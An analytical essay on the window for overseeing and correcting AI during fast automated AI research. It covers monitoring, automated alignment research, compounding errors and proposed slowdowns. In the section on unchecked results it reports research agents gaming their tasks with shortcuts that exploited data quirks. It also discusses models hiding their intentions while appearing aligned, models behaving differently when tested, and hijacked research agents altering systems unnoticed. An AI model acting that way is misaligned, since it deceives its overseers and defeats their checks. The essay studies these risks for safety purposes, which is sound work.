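| 6 months | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 2-year row matches Lifland's median forecast for the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. People can work on several faults at once, but some faults only appear after they fix an earlier one, so the number of consecutive rounds of fixes matters.

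These counts make short windows look better than they are, because they assume that the first fault appears on the first day. If a fault appears in month 8 of an 18-month window, the 10 months left are too few for a 12-month round. People could correct only the faults that appeared in the first 6 months, a third of the window. In a 10-year window, they could correct any fault that appeared in the first 9 years.

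AI could speed up the response to faults as well as its own progress. If it found remedies ten times as fast, finding one would take two weeks instead of 5 months, and a full round would take 7.5 months. The 18-month window would then allow two rounds. Even if AI found a remedy instantly, people would still need 7 months to notice the fault and apply the fix.

People already can't look at most of what AI does inside a leading company. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform. Automatic monitors checked over a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked about 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. At five minutes each, one person could review the blocked decisions in a little under a working year. Reviewing all billion at that rate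 would take more than 40,000 people a full year, so people depend on other software to choose which decisions they see.

### Handing safety research to AI

One plan for a short window is to have AI do much of the safety work while people can still judge the results. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that it would build a roughly human-level AI system to research *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. It would then use a great deal of computing power to scale up that system's work. OpenAI gave itself four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in less than a year, but other researchers kept working on the idea.

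The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the plan in two essays from 2025. *AI for AI Safety* describes two feedback loops, one in which AI makes AI more capable and another in which AI improves the safeguards. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is good enough to help a lot with safety but people can still stop it from taking control. The longer AI stays at that level, the more safety work people can get from it.

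Whether the second loop keeps up with the first depends partly on how companies divide their resources. According to Infobae, 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety. Moving another 6 percentage points to safety would double its share and cut the computing power for other research and development by about 6%. A company could speed up safety research a good deal without slowing its other work much, provided it had enough useful safety experiments to run.

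OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but thinks progress there is unlikely to be fast enough for companies to safely use the full speed-up that AI could bring to pretraining. He thinks a burst of pretraining discoveries could come as early as 2027.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In 2026 Anthropic tested part of this plan on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People will eventually have to train AI that is smarter than they are. Nobody can test this directly yet, so researchers use a weak model in place of the people and a stronger model in place of the superhuman AI. The weak model labels the training examples, getting some of them wrong, and researchers test whether the strong model learns to do better than the weak one.

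Researchers score the result by how much of the gap between the two models they recover:

gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

Say the teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the student would get 80% if it learned from perfect labels. A student that gets 60% has recovered none of the gap, one that gets 70% has recovered half, and one that gets 80% has recovered all of it.

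In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings and code in a forum, and recovered 97%. In the example above, that improvement would raise the student's score from about 65% to 79%. The agents worked 800 hours in total, far more than the two people could have worked in a week, but cost only about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

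The best method also worked on other kinds of question, though less consistently. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics and made the coding results worse. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. They write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they suspect they adapted the method badly, but also that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data the agents used to develop them.

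In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the kind. For deception it averaged 85%, compared with 20% for proposals by six experienced safety researchers. This comparison understates the researchers' ability, because they had at most eight hours and couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one.

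In the most relevant result for a short window, Anthropic had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, train a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If companies can do this reliably, each generation of AI could, within days, do much of the work of aligning the next.

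These experiments relied on knowledge and tests that people won't have when AI is far beyond them. In the weak-to-strong study, researchers knew the right answers and could work out how well the student would do with perfect labels. In the later study, researchers already had tests for each kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic points out that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have a test. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements last through a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

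### Results that nobody can check

The agents cheated, too. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Wen and colleagues had collected coding solutions from several language models, and an agent learned to tell which solutions came from the same model and how often that model was right. Limiting how often agents could submit answers didn't help unless the limit was extremely strict.

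The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the results. In the later study, a monitoring model found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says future models might not.

One objection to the plan is that the people who most need AI's help with alignment are the least able to tell whether that help is any good. Suppose AI proposes 100 safety methods, of which 10 work. If reviewers approve 90% of the methods that work and 10% of those that don't, they approve 18, and half of those work. If the methods become harder to judge and reviewers approve half of those that don't work, they approve 54, and only one in six works. Asking AI for 1,000 methods doesn't improve that proportion.

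Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a proof that a computer can verify, and some alignment problems are like this. But suppose an AI argues that its successor will still obey people once it has enough power to safely ignore them. Nobody can test this by giving the successor that power, since people might not be able to take it back if the argument is wrong.

In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?*, Carlsmith says he thinks the difficulty is more serious for conceptual arguments than for experiments. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using what we learn from it to get better at judging the rest. Anthropic has a similar hope for weak-to-strong supervision. If agents find a method that works in many fields, researchers could use it to train AI to judge work that has no clear score, such as planning a research project.

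Both replies depend on a method continuing to work where people can't check it. That is more plausible if the method has already worked on many problems that people can check, and building that record takes time. Anthropic says its researchers can still interpret what the agents did and why, but warns that AI could eventually produce an "alien science" that people struggle to verify. It expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to evaluating them.

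### Errors that build up over generations

If each AI trains the next, small errors could accumulate. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to train a more powerful successor without human help by the end of 2028. It also reports his calculation of how alignment errors could compound. If an alignment method is 99.9% accurate and each generation inherits the errors of the last, the accuracy after n generations is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500.

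How worrying this is depends on how long a generation takes. If each needs a month of training, 50 generations take just over four years and 500 take nearly 42. Fitting 500 generations into an 18-month window would require a new one almost every day, which seems unlikely for full training runs, though smaller updates to a finished model could come that fast.

The calculation also assumes that nobody fixes any errors. If people found and fixed nine tenths of the new errors in each generation, accuracy after 500 generations would be about 95% instead of 61%. They would need time between generations, and a company that retrained its model every day would have to leave the fixes to AI.

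"95% accurate" is also ambiguous when applied to an AI's goals. It could mean that the model behaves badly in 5% of situations, which people will probably notice soon, or that there is a 5% chance it is working against them and hiding it, which they may not notice. Clark worries about the second kind of error too, since a model could get scores that make it look aligned while hiding what it intends to do.

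### Why tests wear out

Before people can correct a fault or slow down, they need to know how capable AI is. METR's very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which Lee discusses, shows how hard capability is to measure once a model solves the hardest tasks on a test. Claude Mythos Preview was at the top of what METR could measure without new tasks.

METR can write longer tasks, but it also has to find out how long they take people. Its estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun implies that skilled work costs about $156 an hour. For a collection of 100 tasks, each with three human attempts, the bill at that rate would be:

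| Length of each task | Cost of human attempts |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | $750,000 |
| 160 hours (a working month) | $7.5 million |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | $94 million |

The real costs could be higher, because people fail more often at very long tasks and METR times only the successful attempts. Large AI companies could pay even the costs in the last row. But timing people on one-year tasks takes at least a year, however much a company spends. If AI time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about sevenfold in that year, so the test could be out of date by the time it is ready.

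Dropping the human comparison makes tests cheaper, because researchers can compare each model with the previous one or have AI write and mark the tasks. But the results no longer show how far AI is from the best humans, as with OpenAI's recent scores for office work.

Safety tests also become outdated because, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent or artificial details. A setting that looked real to one generation may be obviously fake to the next, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Surprisingly, OpenAI found that the models that think most about how they are being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still useful for comparing models.

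### What outsiders can see

AI companies use their newest models before they release them, so the public sees progress late. According to Zvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration at Anthropic became clear only when METR included unreleased models.

A delay before outsiders learn what a model can do can use up much of a short window. If a company starts using a model six months before anyone outside knows its abilities, a regulator has only 12 months left of an 18-month window. That is just enough for one 12-month round of correction, provided the fault is visible on the first day. A seven-month delay leaves 11 months, which is too short for even one round.

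Zvi notes that Anthropic's redactions to METR's report include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help others judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had a similar problem. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR got answers to more than two dozen questions about it, but other readers had to rely on METR's judgement.

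The policy institute RAND found in October 2026 that nobody systematically reports how much of the research AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of each improvement comes from AI's ideas (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*). No AI system that companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

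Because the speed of future progress is uncertain, RAND recommends policies that would work reasonably well whether it is fast or slow. Better reporting seems to be one such policy, since it could shorten the time people take to notice a problem without slowing AI down. In the earlier example, cutting that time from 5 months to 1 shortens a round from 12 months to 8, so two rounds fit in an 18-month window instead of one. If AI also found remedies ten times as fast, a round would take 3.5 months and five would fit in the same window.

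Sarma and colleagues also warn that AI research agents have the same access as company insiders to code, data and models. Someone who took over such an agent could subtly change the AI systems it helps to build. These changes might go unnoticed for a long time, because the company would be using similar agents to look for them.

### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

People could also try to make the window longer. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI wants the main condition for the first limit to be that people can monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they became more capable.

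OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. It argues that new abilities have appeared as models got better at predicting text. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main dataset, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully step by step, and a model at about 0.76 started solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A limit on loss could therefore stop companies before they reach an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

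Infobae points out that OpenAI did not propose a number, a deadline or anyone to enforce the limit. Pachocki gave only an example of what companies should achieve first, a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

Kaplan welcomed the figures but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. According to IT之家, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, while o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

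Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizons rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Kaplan also worries that companies could respond by finding ways to lower a model's measured ability without making it less capable. Different training data already make it hard to compare losses between companies. Companies would also have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic's other concern is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

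There is some evidence that limiting pretraining could make models less safe. IT之家 reports that among Anthropic's recent models, the larger ones score lower on an automated measure of misaligned behaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A company that couldn't make its models larger might rely more on reinforcement learning to improve smaller ones. But Kaplan warns that the scores are hard to interpret because models are increasingly aware of being tested.

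Kaplan would combine several measures instead, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and figures on how much AI speeds up research. This would catch a model like o3, which a limit on loss alone would miss. But a company might be above one limit and below another, so somebody would have to decide which limit applies. Loss gives a single number, which companies can calculate before they spend anything on later training.

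### Waiting before the next generation

Kaplan also suggests that companies wait before using a new model to develop its successor. Infobae reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed requiring such a wait by law, perhaps for 60 to 90 days.

A wait between generations would lengthen the window most, proportionally, when progress was fastest. If AI crosses the window in six generations of six months each, the window lasts three years, and a wait of two to three months per generation lengthens it by a third to a half. If each generation takes one month, the same wait lengthens the window from six months to between 18 and 24, which allows one or two 12-month rounds of correction instead of none.

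The gain might be smaller in practice. Researchers would keep working with older models during the wait, so each generation could be a bigger step than before. Companies would also need to agree on what counts as a new model, or they could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates.

Anthropic voluntarily put off pretraining its next leading model from November until January, six weeks or more, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. But smaller research projects continued, and six weeks is only about an eighth of a 12-month round.

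OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, which is why it wants every company to follow the same standards. Agreeing on them may be legally difficult. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google DeepMind publicly supported slowing down. Infobae reports that six days later, four paying subscribers sued, claiming the companies had agreed to hold back improvements to their products. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid some of this problem, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, thinks only a law can ensure that companies comply. Infobae's columnist is more suspicious of the companies' motives, because a company that slows down loses customers unless its competitors slow down too.

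UA.News reports that Amodei's proposed law would also require companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and would put independent assessors inside the companies. These rules would let outsiders learn about a new model sooner, even if nobody slowed down.

### Risks of a longer window

A longer window also gives people more time to misuse AI that is powerful but not yet far beyond them. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe. The total risk is about 1.5% over 18 months and about 9.6% over 10 years. The longer window would be safer overall only if the extra rounds of correction reduced other risks, such as losing control of AI, by more than 8 percentage points.

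That comparison depends on the yearly risk staying the same, and people could reduce that risk by strengthening their defences. According to OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, describes a "defenders window", a limited period in which the best AI can help defenders. OpenAI expects open models, which anyone can download, to come increasingly close to the abilities of today's leading models. The window would shrink if only the leading companies slowed down, but a slowdown by everyone would preserve the defenders' lead for longer.

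Rivalry between countries creates a similar problem. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without falling behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at about 6 to 7 months. By Amodei's reasoning, the US could lengthen an 18-month window to about two years, which would allow one more 12-month round.

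ChinaTalk thinks the US could slow down by more than that, because Chinese companies progress partly by learning from American models and methods. It estimates they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this. If American companies held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But holding back a release doesn't slow progress inside the company, so it wouldn't lengthen the window for overseeing AI there. Restricting computing power or the use of AI in research would lengthen it, though ChinaTalk expects the US would then lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

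An international agreement could remove this limit. In May 2023 Altman and Brockman suggested an annual cap on the growth of the most powerful AI and an international body like the one for nuclear energy. The Decoder reports that Altman and Pachocki have since called for a body that could slow development if necessary. Without an agreement, somebody has to decide how much of the lead to give up. When Qian asked people in Washington how big a lead the US would need to slow down comfortably, nobody had a clear answer.
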